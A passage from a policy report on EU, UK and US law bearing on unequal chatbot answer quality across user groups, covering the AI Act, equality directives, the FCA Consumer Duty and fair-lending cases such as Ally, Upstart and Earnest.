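Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias, and Article 4a helps them do so. For everyone else, including deployers of high-risk systems, Article 4a "does not create any obligation" to detect or correct bias. A company that runs a general chatbot outside the high-risk class may therefore collect ethnicity data under Article 4a's conditions to look for a gap in answer quality, but it does not have to. Companies do not need Article 4a to use data on traits such as schooling, age or sex, which are not special categories,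 though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

### General-purpose models

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before then. Providers must keep technical documentation, including a description of any methods they used to detect identifiable biases in their training data. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. Neither rule requires the provider to compare how accurate the model's answers are for different groups of users.

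Providers of the most capable models have additional duties, because the Act presumes that models trained with very large amounts of computing power can pose "systemic risks". These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. A systemic risk can concern fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination, but it must also be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact in the EU, and be able to spread at scale through products built on those models.

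A dialect gap of a few points in a leading model is probably not a systemic risk. The gap could spread, since thousands of companies may build on the same model, but it is much harder to show that it is specific to advanced capabilities. Yang found dialect gaps in small models as well as in GPT-5.5, and such gaps often reflect scarce training data. A large gap on health or legal questions would be a stronger case for systemic risk, especially if people relied on the model because of its advanced abilities.

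Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. They must also consider whether their model creates other systemic risks, including discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights. They can leave answer-quality gaps out of the full assessment if they conclude that the risk is not systemic.

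A signatory that treated unequal answers as a systemic risk would have to assign responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the responsibilities to assign as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and says the people who hold them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. European Parliament Research points out that signing the Code does not create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act. The Commission has not yet requested harmonised standards for these models.

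The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a systemic risk or restrict the model's availability, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could fine a provider for failing to document how it looked for bias in its training data, but not yet for failing to monitor a grading tutor, because the high-risk duties have not started. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have made no decision about unequal answer quality.

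The AI Office also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems that form part of a very large online platform. It can order access to these systems, inspect the company's premises and impose daily penalties. Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, would qualify on both grounds, since it runs on Amazon's own model inside a store that the EU has designated as a very large online platform. But the Office can use these powers only to enforce duties set elsewhere in the Act, which has no accuracy requirement for shopping chatbots.

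The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may do more in that case. It requires very large platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination, at least once a year, and to have independent auditors check their compliance. The European Parliament and Council describe those assessments and audits as the starting point for examining an AI system built into such a platform. Amazon would therefore have reason to include Rufus in its yearly assessment and to consider whether Rufus serves some customers worse than others. The Digital Services Act does not require platforms to compare error rates, but an assessment that ignored published evidence of a dialect gap would be hard to defend to an auditor.

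## European equality law and Britain's Consumer Duty

European equality law covers many chatbots that the AI Act's accuracy rules leave out, because it applies to goods and services generally, while those rules apply only to high-risk uses. It bans discrimination but doesn't require private companies to look for it. Britain's financial regulator, however, expressly requires firms to compare how different groups of customers fare.

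### Indirect discrimination in goods and services

The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 covers goods and services offered to the public, as well as education, health care and social protection. These services include a shop's chatbot and probably a free general chatbot. A 2004 directive bans sex discrimination in goods and services, but excludes education and the content of media and advertising, so a tutoring chatbot that explained physics worse to girls would probably not be covered. For religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, the EU's equality directives apply only to employment, though many member states' own laws cover more.

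Both directives ban direct and indirect discrimination. An organisation can justify a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group if the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

Once claimants establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company has to prove that there was none. National law may let claimants use statistics to establish those facts. A user might rely on a matched-prompt test of a dialect, together with evidence about who speaks it. A company that has never compared answer quality between groups would have few figures to rebut that evidence.

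### CHEZ and the electricity meters

The Bulgarian electricity company CHEZ usually mounted its meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In one mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, it put them at about six metres because of earlier tampering and illegal connections, according to Law & Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015). Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop there and said she was not Roma, could no longer read her meter to check her bills.

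The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), held that she could still rely on the directive because she suffered alongside her Roma neighbours. It left the final decision to a Bulgarian court. If CHEZ had chosen the district because its residents were Roma, that would be direct discrimination. If it had acted only to stop tampering, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice thought the high meters seemed disproportionate even if people in the district had abused them. According to the Open Society Foundations, CHEZ agreed to move the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled.

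Someone who writes in a dialect could therefore challenge a chatbot without belonging to the ethnic group that mainly speaks it. The disadvantage has to fall particularly on people of a given ethnic origin, but it doesn't have to be severe, and European law has no fixed threshold like the American 80% rule.

CHEZ also argued that the Court should compare Nikolova's district only with others that had as much tampering. The Court instead required CHEZ to justify any disadvantageous measure that it applied in a mainly Roma district but not elsewhere (EU Law Analysis, 2015). By the same reasoning, a company could not compare dialect speakers only with other people whose wording its chatbot handles poorly. It could still object to a comparison between users who asked about different subjects.

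The company would then have to justify the gap. A court would ask whether the company could have kept the chatbot affordable while doing less harm, for example by passing unclear questions to a person.

### Country of birth is not ethnic origin

A 2017 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet*, makes it harder to connect a trait with ethnicity. Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied for a car loan with his partner. The lender asked him for a copy of his passport or residence permit because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and its close trading partners. It asked his Danish-born partner for no additional documents.

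Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded Huskic compensation, but the Court of Justice found no direct or indirect discrimination based on ethnic origin. Ethnic origin depends on several factors, including language, religion and cultural background, so a court cannot infer it from country of birth alone. The lender's rule also applied to everyone born outside those countries, and the Court required proof that it disadvantaged people of a particular ethnic origin.

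The equality lawyer Farkas asks in lecture slides whether this ruling went too far. The criticism is fair, since a rule that burdened most immigrants could seem lawful because it affected too many ethnic groups at once.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed much of that loophole in December 2025, when it ruled on a Danish law that aimed to reduce public family housing in areas where more than half the residents were "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Court's summary of the judgment, explains that the disadvantage need not affect only one ethnic origin. An increased risk of losing one's home can also count as less favourable treatment. This helps chatbot users who face a higher risk of wrong answers but don't get one every time.

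Suppose a German energy supplier's chatbot often fails when customers write in Kiezdeutsch, a variety of German common among young people in ethnically mixed city districts. Speakers often drop articles and prepositions, as in "ich geh Kino" for "I'm going to the cinema". A claimant could not prove direct discrimination just by pointing to the dialect, because language is only one sign of ethnic origin. For indirect discrimination, she would need evidence that people from certain ethnic groups write such sentences much more often than others. Since the 2025 judgment, it should not matter that some of these people have Turkish families and others Arab or Kurdish ones.

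If the chatbot misinterprets a Bavarian's dialect, that person would probably have no claim, because speaking Bavarian does not make someone a member of a separate ethnic group. The directive also does not cover different treatment based on nationality, so the distinction between citizenship and origin matters here, as it does under American law.

### Unfair practices and the Digital Services Act

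The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive works much like the American ban on deceptive practices. An authority can ask a company for evidence of the accuracy it advertises, but the directive does not require a company that makes no accuracy claims to measure answer quality by group.

The Digital Services Act requires more of the largest services. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It appears to be the first chatbot with a designation of its own. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks to fundamental rights.

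The designation may not cover every use of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base, and that the chat function does not necessarily search the web. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system", but the Commission has not decided this yet.

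Vetted outside researchers will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. With that data, they could estimate how often real users from different groups get wrong answers, but they would still need a way to tell which group each user belongs to.

An assessment that counts only one kind of error can mislead. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems that detect harmful messages in eleven languages and found that the language a system handles worst can look the most fairly treated when researchers report only false alarms. A chatbot company that counted only wrongful refusals could make a similar mistake, because a model may rarely refuse requests in a language but often answer them incorrectly.

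### Britain's Equality Act

The Equality Act 2010 applies in England, Wales and Scotland. Section 19 defines indirect discrimination much as the EU directives do, and section 29 bans discrimination by anyone who provides a service to the public, whether or not users pay. The Act also treats providing a service below the provider's usual quality as a failure to provide it. This wording fits an answer-quality gap better than that of any American civil rights statute.

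British law also protects more traits. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 covers disability, age, religion and sexual orientation as well as race and sex, though in services the age protection applies only to adults. It does not cover lack of schooling. Race includes nationality and national origins. A Scottish court accepted in 2000 that the English and the Scots have different national origins, so a chatbot that misread text written in Scots might disadvantage a protected group.

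In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test before promotion. Ethnic minority and older candidates passed less often, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain the cause. A chatbot user would likewise have to show a disparity and her own disadvantage, but not what inside the model produced them, a requirement that could have defeated many claims about language models.

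The Court added that "a wise employer will monitor how his policies and practices impact upon various groups", but this was advice and did not create a duty. If a company's indirect discrimination was unintentional, a court must consider other remedies before it awards damages.

### Bridges and the public sector

Section 149, the public sector equality duty, also requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity whenever they exercise their functions.

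South Wales Police breached this duty when it used live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had never checked that the software "does not have an unacceptable bias on grounds of race or sex". This failure was enough to breach the duty, even though the court did not find that the software was biased.

The force made two main excuses that a chatbot buyer could also make. The first was that the manufacturer kept its training data confidential, which the court found understandable but irrelevant to the force's own duty. The second was that officers checked each match before stopping anyone, to which the court replied that people also make mistakes. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory published tests of the software for the police. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended setting,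 but at lower settings Black people were more likely to be falsely matched.

*Bridges* matters for every public authority in England and Wales, including councils, hospitals and state schools, and for private companies when they carry out public functions. Scottish courts don't have to follow it, but section 149 applies there as well. A council that uses an assistant to assess benefit claims should therefore test it for bias or get independent evidence, and do so again as the system changes. The duty does not bind Amazon when it runs a shopping chatbot, or OpenAI when it answers a private user's tax question. Because the duty concerns how an authority makes decisions, a council that had tested carefully could satisfy section 149 and still face a claim over a remaining gap in answer quality.

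### The Consumer Duty's rule on customer groups

The Consumer Duty, set by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has expressly required banks, insurers and other financial firms to monitor customer outcomes since July 31, 2023. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes* requires monitoring that enables a firm to identify whether "any group of retail customers is experiencing different outcomes compared to another group" for the same product. If one group is getting worse outcomes, the firm "must take appropriate action to address the situation".

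The rule does not limit "group" to protected characteristics, so a bank could compare customers who write in a dialect, have little schooling or speak English as a second language with other customers. The bank must also monitor its communications and customer support, so a chatbot that explains how to dispute a payment falls within the duty.

An average can easily hide such a gap. Suppose the chatbot resolves 97% of queries for most customers, but only 85% for the 5% who write in a second language. Its overall rate would be 96.4%, and the bank would miss the problem if it checked only that figure.

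The bank must have a process for finding the root cause when customers do not get the support or information they need. The FCA makes an exception for a product's inherent risks if the bank reasonably believed the customer had understood and accepted them. This exception can cover a loss on shares, but it is unlikely to cover a wrong answer about how to dispute a payment.

The duty still applies when a bank buys its chatbot from another company. Under the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022), the bank remains responsible for customer support that it outsources and should have systems to monitor it. The guidance also warns against relying on complaints, citing research in which 18.6% of bank and building society customers who had a problem did not report it. Complaints are probably even less useful for detecting wrong answers, because many customers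 never discover the mistake.

### What firms record and what the FCA has found

The FCA lets firms decide which records they need under its general record-keeping rules, but it requires that the board receive a report at least once a year on the results of monitoring and any action required. The FCA's *Targeted Clarifications of Handbook Materials Instrument 2026* (2026) also requires the board to confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm complies. The amendments simplified the wording of the Consumer Duty but kept the comparison between groups.

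Firms have been slow to make that comparison well. The FCA examined the first annual reports of 180 firms for its *Consumer Duty Board Reports* review. It found improvement in the second year's reports but wanted further progress, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026).

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026), a review that included a survey of 56 firms, found that some firms had limited evidence of how outcomes differed across customer groups. Others used figures such as conversion rates without defining a good outcome. One firm put all its vulnerable customers into a single category, so it could not tell whether people with health problems fared differently from people short of money.

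The Consumer Duty has so far done little for answer quality, as one of the FCA's examples of good practice shows. A firm added an AI chatbot that directed customers to the right team and looked for keywords suggesting vulnerability. Average first response time fell from 22 hours to under two minutes, and resolution time fell from four days to under three hours. These are large improvements in speed, but the figures would not show whether the chatbot sent some groups to the wrong team more often, or missed signs of vulnerability in customers who didn't use the keywords.

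### What the FCA says about AI, and what firms object to

The FCA applies its existing rules to AI instead of writing separate ones. PwC, which advises financial firms, concludes from FCA statements, including an April 2025 update on AI, that the Consumer Duty will be a primary test for AI that deals with customers. In July 2026 the FCA published the Mills Review of AI's effects on retail finance. Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework* reports that the review emphasised that firms remain responsible for customer outcomes even when an AI system acts autonomously.

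In October the FCA followed with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and AI testing programmes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) describes the examples as help in applying the existing framework, so firms did not get a new test for comparing the accuracy of a chatbot's answers between groups.

The Consumer Duty does not cover a general chatbot just because people ask it about their pensions. Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reports that the FCA is considering whether tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini should come under regulatory oversight. For now, the monitoring rule protects someone who asks her bank's chatbot about a mortgage, but usually not someone who asks ChatGPT the same question.

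Firms object mostly to the Duty's reach, cost and vagueness. The FCA's *Consumer Duty requirements review* reports that wholesale firms, which deal mainly with other businesses, raised concerns about how the Duty applies to them, and that the FCA is trying to reduce the time and cost of compliance. PwC says the lack of prescriptive guidance leaves firms unsure how to monitor outcomes when AI deals with customers. *‘An essential guiding light for firms’* (Sanders, 2026) reports that industry experts broadly welcomed the Mills Review, though some warned that regulators and firms needed to stay aligned.

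The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Under the rule, each bank chooses which groups to compare, how to measure a good answer and how large a gap requires action, so two banks could monitor very differently and both believe they comply. But a more detailed rule might not suit both a mortgage chatbot and a fraud hotline, and it would need frequent updates as models change.

In practice, answer quality is hard to measure precisely for small groups. The firm that combined its vulnerable customers told the FCA that it had too few cases to divide them further. If a chatbot answers 38 out of 40 customers in a group correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%. A firm can collect results for longer or add matched-prompt tests, which do not depend on how many customers ask.

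## Lessons from fair-lending enforcement

American lenders have compared how they treat different racial groups for decades, although no statute expressly tells them to. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 banned credit discrimination by sex and marital status, and since 1976 it has also covered race, color, religion, national origin and age. Lenders tested because regulators held them liable for unintended disparities, examined their files and, for mortgages, published data that anyone could analyse. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew its rule on unintended disparities, so observers can begin to see how much testing lenders continue to do when they face less liability.

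### How a ban on discrimination led to testing

The Federal Reserve Board wrote Regulation B to implement the ECOA, and the CFPB took it over in 2011. From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact. According to the official commentary, quoted in the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a neutral practice with a disproportionate effect could be unlawful unless it met a genuine business need that a less disparate practice could not reasonably meet as well. A lender with a minimum credit score therefore had reason to check whether the minimum excluded more Black than white applicants, whether it predicted defaults, and whether a less disparate rule would predict them as well.

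Lenders also had to expect examiners. Under procedures that federal bank regulators published in 2009, examiners choose a product and a protected group, compare approval rates and prices, and then read individual files. They might find that a loan officer helped a white applicant with a weak file to qualify but rejected a similar Black applicant. The ECOA requires regulators to refer a suspected pattern of discrimination to the Justice Department, so a careful lender would run the same comparison before the examiners arrived.

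Mortgage lenders also face public scrutiny, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most of them to report their applications. Since 1990 the reports have included applicants' race, sex and income. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied a sample of 1990 applications, in which lenders had rejected 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white applicants. They collected credit histories, debts and other details missing from the public data. Adjusting for these reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8. The public data had overstated the gap between comparable applicants but helped identify a disparity worth investigating.

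For most other loans, Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex. This keeps loan officers from using the information, but also leaves lenders without the data they need to find disparities. Small-business lending is a partial exception because a 2010 law requires lenders to collect such data. According to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a rule of May 1, 2026 cut back that collection and removed prices and reasons for denial from it. The remaining data can show whether denial rates differ between groups, but provide much less evidence of why.

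### The privilege for self-tests

A lender that looks for discrimination may create evidence against itself. In 1996 Congress dealt with this by giving lenders a privilege for voluntary self-tests. Regulators and claimants can't obtain the results or use them against the lender if the test meets these conditions:

- The lender designed the test specifically to check its compliance with the ECOA.
- The test produces information that the lender could not get from its loan files or other credit records.
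- If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the lender takes appropriate corrective action.

The self-test privilege does not cover whether a test took place, or its scope and method. A lender loses the privilege by voluntarily disclosing the results or by relying on them in its defense. A lender may also ask applicants about their race for a qualifying self-test, although such questions are generally banned.

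The privilege covers testers who pose as customers but not a statistical analysis of existing loans, because the information has to be new. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes a 2024 study of small-business lending in which the CFPB and the Justice Department used testers. Black and white testers posing as well-qualified business owners made 100 visits to 23 financial institutions. Bank employees gave the Black testers less encouragement to apply and more often steered them to products they had not requested.

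The 2026 amendments barely changed the privilege. Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* mentions only one change to it, the deletion of a phrase about prospective applicants who say a lender discouraged them.

### Ally: a disparity measured with estimated race

Car dealers often arrange their customers' loans. Ally, one of the largest car lenders, quoted dealers an interest rate based on the borrower's credit risk and let them add a mark-up and keep part of it. In March 2013 the CFPB published a bulletin warning lenders that they could be liable under the ECOA for racial disparities in such mark-ups.

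That December the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that Black borrowers with Ally loans had paid mark-ups about 0.29 percentage points higher than those white borrowers paid, which cost the average Black borrower more than $300 over the life of the loan. The alleged difference was about 0.20 points for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. Ally did not admit discrimination but agreed to pay $80 million in compensation for an estimated 235,000 borrowers and an $18 million penalty.

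Since Ally could not ask its borrowers about race, the government had estimated it from surnames and addresses. Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, tested the method in 2014 for a trade group of lenders, using mortgage data that recorded race. The method identified fewer than a quarter of the Black borrowers when it counted people as Black only if their estimated probability of being Black was at least 80%. The CFPB used the probabilities themselves instead of a cut-off. The consultants found this more accurate but said it still overstated the disparities.

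Errors in estimating borrowers' race can distort a gap in either direction. Suppose the true difference in mark-ups is 0.30 points, but a third of the borrowers labelled Black are white people with typical white mark-ups. The measured difference shrinks to about 0.20 points. If the mislabelled white borrowers instead live in mostly Black neighborhoods where dealers charge everyone more, the method moves their high mark-ups from the white average to the Black one, which makes the gap look wider. Counting too many Black borrowers would also raise the total compensation, even if the average gap were right.

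The lenders also argued that the government had left out legitimate reasons for mark-ups to differ, such as a competing offer that forced a dealer to cut its price. The government answered that the rate Ally quoted to the dealer already reflected credit risk. Because Ally settled, no court decided either dispute.

Congress canceled the bulletin but left the settlement in place. In December 2017 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the bulletin counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel agency rules by a simple majority. Both chambers voted to cancel it, and President Trump signed the resolution in May 2018. The CFPB may not issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation. The resolution did not amend the ECOA or Regulation B, so lenders' liability for mark-ups was formally unchanged, but they had reason to expect less enforcement.

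### Upstart: how accurate an alternative has to be

Upstart's lending model uses data on applicants' education and finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, requested quotes for imaginary borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. A matched-prompt test uses the same method but varies the dialect of the prompt instead of the borrower's college.

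In December 2020, Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to appoint the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm had to determine whether Upstart's lending model caused an adverse impact on a protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative would predict equally well. It published four reports, starting with *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021).

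The second report found statistically and practically significant gaps in approval between Black and non-Hispanic white applicants. Relman Colfax had not adjusted these gaps for creditworthiness. Its method treated them as a reason to search for alternatives, not as a violation in themselves. Leaving out the adjustment makes sense at this stage, because a monitor who controls for everything the model uses will hide any disparity those inputs cause.

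A search of this kind usually involves training many versions of a model, for example with some variables removed, and comparing their accuracy and disparities. In its third report, in September 2022, Relman Colfax identified a version that would probably have been viable. But Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so Relman Colfax could only recommend applying the same method to the current and later models.

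The monitor finished in March 2024. It had found no variables that acted as close proxies for protected groups and no disparities in pricing, but the approval gap for Black applicants remained, according to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024). Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations but rejected the monitor's alternative model because it considered the loss of accuracy unacceptable. Upstart proposed its own alternative, which it said could substantially reduce the gap, but the monitor did not validate that claim, and the parties reached an impasse.

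The parties disagreed about how closely an alternative model's performance must match the original's. In the final report, Relman Colfax favored accounting for uncertainty in how any model will perform. If two models' expected accuracy differs by less than the likely measurement error, the original may not be more accurate. A rule requiring exactly equal performance would therefore exclude alternatives over differences that could be noise. American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* quotes the report as calling this issue "critical".

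The old commentary to Regulation B supported both sides. The test was whether an alternative could "reasonably" meet the business need "as well", and "as well" favors Upstart while "reasonably" favors the monitor. The monitor had the better statistical argument, but Upstart's concern was legitimate, since even a small real loss of accuracy can be expensive across many thousands of loans.

### Earnest: a state acts on a failure to test

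Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million in July 2025. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage automated process that Earnest had used since 2014. Its "knockout rules" rejected some applicants, and one rule denied applications because of immigration status.

The state also objected to a variable called the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate of loan defaults at the school an applicant attended. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), using this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. An applicant who had never missed a payment could get worse terms because other people from the same school had defaulted.

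The state also alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff and had not tested the models for disparate impact. These two allegations are more relevant to language models. The state treated the failure to test as part of the unlawful conduct, much as the FTC had with Rite Aid. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to drop the variable and the immigration rule, adopt written policies on AI, test its models and report regularly to the attorney general.

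The state relied on its consumer protection statute and on federal fair-lending law. Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, calls the result a roadmap for what states expect of automated lending. A similar case today would have to rely more on state law.

### The CFPB drops the effects test

The CFPB's amendments to Regulation B, published on April 22, 2026, took effect on July 21. The regulation now states that the ECOA does not provide for the effects (disparate-impact) test. Lenders still may not intentionally favor or disadvantage a group by designing or applying neutral criteria as proxies for a protected characteristic. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its examinations and enforcement.

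The CFPB relies mainly on the wording of the ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. It reads this phrase as a ban on treating people differently because of those traits. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that the CFPB found no wording about effects in the statute and rejected the older interpretation for relying on legislative history. The CFPB also shared the Justice Department's constitutional concern about balancing outcomes by race, and said the effects test might deter lenders from adopting policies that expand credit.

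Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, the decision that established disparate impact in employment, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the ECOA in 1976. The National Fair Housing Alliance adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the ECOA to intentional discrimination. It also objects that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from five decades of the effects test. Lenders don't have to reject one creditworthy applicant to approve another, so removing an unnecessary barrier need not hurt anyone.

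The objection about racial balancing is persuasive, but the one about wording is weaker. In *Griggs*, "on the basis of" was the Court's own phrase, not Title VII's. The Court later explained that Title VII covers effects because it forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee. The ECOA has no such words. Opponents therefore need the Court to give weight to the ECOA's history and purpose, and according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the Court's conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

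The procedure also drew criticism. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the public sent about 64,500 comments during a 32-day comment period that included Thanksgiving, and that the CFPB said most of them opposed the proposal. Twenty-one state attorneys general also objected to it.

Two lawsuits against the rule are pending. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two companies that test lenders' models sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the parties will file briefs until January 12, 2027. The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that the rule injured them, because an organization must show interference with its core activities (Mayer Brown, 2026). A second group sued in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair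 Lending Protections*).

Borrowers can also sue lenders directly under the ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading. Courts no longer have to defer to that reading, and no federal appeals court appears to have settled whether the ECOA covers disparate impact.

### What housing and state law leave in place

Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home-equity loans. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the Supreme Court relied on the statute when it allowed these claims in 2015. The federal change matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans.

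Several states' laws also cover those loans. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law. Massachusetts, Illinois and New Jersey also have strong statutes, according to NCLC, and in May Maryland amended its housing law to cover discriminatory effects.

The Mortgage Bankers Association sued New Jersey in September over disparate-impact rules the state adopted in 2025. It argues that the rules conflict with federal law and pressure lenders to consider race, partly because a challenger can use census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, also reports the association's complaint that every member lending in the state must now pay to check for uneven results. The rules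 do not generally require lenders to check, so the complaint is evidence that liability alone can make companies monitor.

### Lessons for answer quality

Companies test less when liability shrinks. BLDS and SolasAI, the two testing companies in the Washington lawsuit, say they have lost work since the CFPB changed its rule. They have an interest in saying so, but Venable also expects some lenders outside the mortgage market to cut back on testing, partly to avoid creating documents that claimants could use. Answer-quality testing will probably follow the same pattern, and British banks and American hospitals will probably do more of it than companies that run general chatbots.

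A privilege could reduce companies' fear that testing will create evidence against them. A matched-prompt test resembles a visit by testers because it produces information that isn't in the company's records, whereas a review of past conversations resembles an analysis of loan files. But the ECOA privilege covers only credit, so it doesn't protect a company that tests a shopping or tax chatbot. Legislators who want more testing could extend the privilege and keep the requirement to correct violations, so that companies couldn't use it to hide a known gap.

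If a company estimates its users' race or ethnicity, it should measure the error in those estimates before it reports a gap. It can test the method on people whose race or ethnicity it knows, such as survey volunteers, and check whether the errors are related to answer quality. Critics of the Ally case could dispute both the size of the gap and the number of victims. A company that reports a range for each will have a stronger case for acting on the result.

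The Upstart monitor's approach to raw gaps also suits chatbots. If immigrants get more wrong answers from a tax chatbot, the company should investigate without assuming either that the chatbot discriminates or that the immigrants' questions are harder. Adjusting for difficulty too early could hide the problem, especially if difficulty is measured by how often the model gets such questions wrong.

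Before it looks for a fix, a company should decide how much accuracy it would give up to narrow a gap in answer quality. It might accept any change that halves the gap between dialects, provided overall accuracy falls by no more than half a percentage point and the test is large enough to detect such a fall. Upstart and its monitor argued about the standard after they had seen the alternative model, when each already knew which outcome it preferred.

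Monitoring also has to keep up with new versions. Upstart replaced its model before the monitor could finish one analysis, and companies update chatbots often. Automatically running a fixed set of test questions before each release is more useful than a thorough yearly study of a model that customers no longer use.

The Earnest settlement suggests that companies should examine the human judgments in their training data. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of different answers. If raters mark down a correct answer because the question contained dialect, the model may learn the same preference. Testing only the finished chatbot would show a gap in answer quality but not its source, so the company should also compare how raters score the same answer to differently worded questions.

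### Where the comparison fails

Lenders record the outcome of each loan application, including the interest rate and later whether the borrower repaid, but someone has to grade a chatbot's answers before their quality can be compared. The chatbot company does have one advantage, since graders can check the answers given to every group, while a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

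Loan applicants have to identify themselves, so a lender has each applicant's name, address and financial history. It can use these to estimate race and find comparable applicants. But a chatbot user may give only an email address or share an account with a relative. Some people use a chatbot without signing in, so the company can't tell whether ten bad answers went to ten people or to one.

Responsibility is usually clearer in lending than with chatbots, because the law can hold the creditor to account. It can still be split, as when the government held Ally liable for a policy that let car dealers choose interest-rate mark-ups. With a chatbot, responsibility can be spread across the companies that train, adapt and deploy the model, and users also affect the result by asking follow-up questions or accepting vague replies. No American statute makes any one of these companies generally responsible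 for equal answer quality.

Tests are much easier to run on chatbots than on lenders. A company can put thousands of matched prompts to a chatbot in a few hours and repeat them after every update, while bank testers have to be recruited, trained and sent to branches. But the prompts can't show how many customers receive worse answers, whereas a lender can usually count its affected applicants from its files once it has estimated their race.

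## Lessons from insurance regulation

Lenders tested for disparities because they could be held liable for them. Colorado went further and ordered insurers to test. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) is one of the closest American precedents for a duty to monitor language models, but more than five years later the state does not appear to have adopted the test that insurers would have to run.

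### Colorado's duty to test

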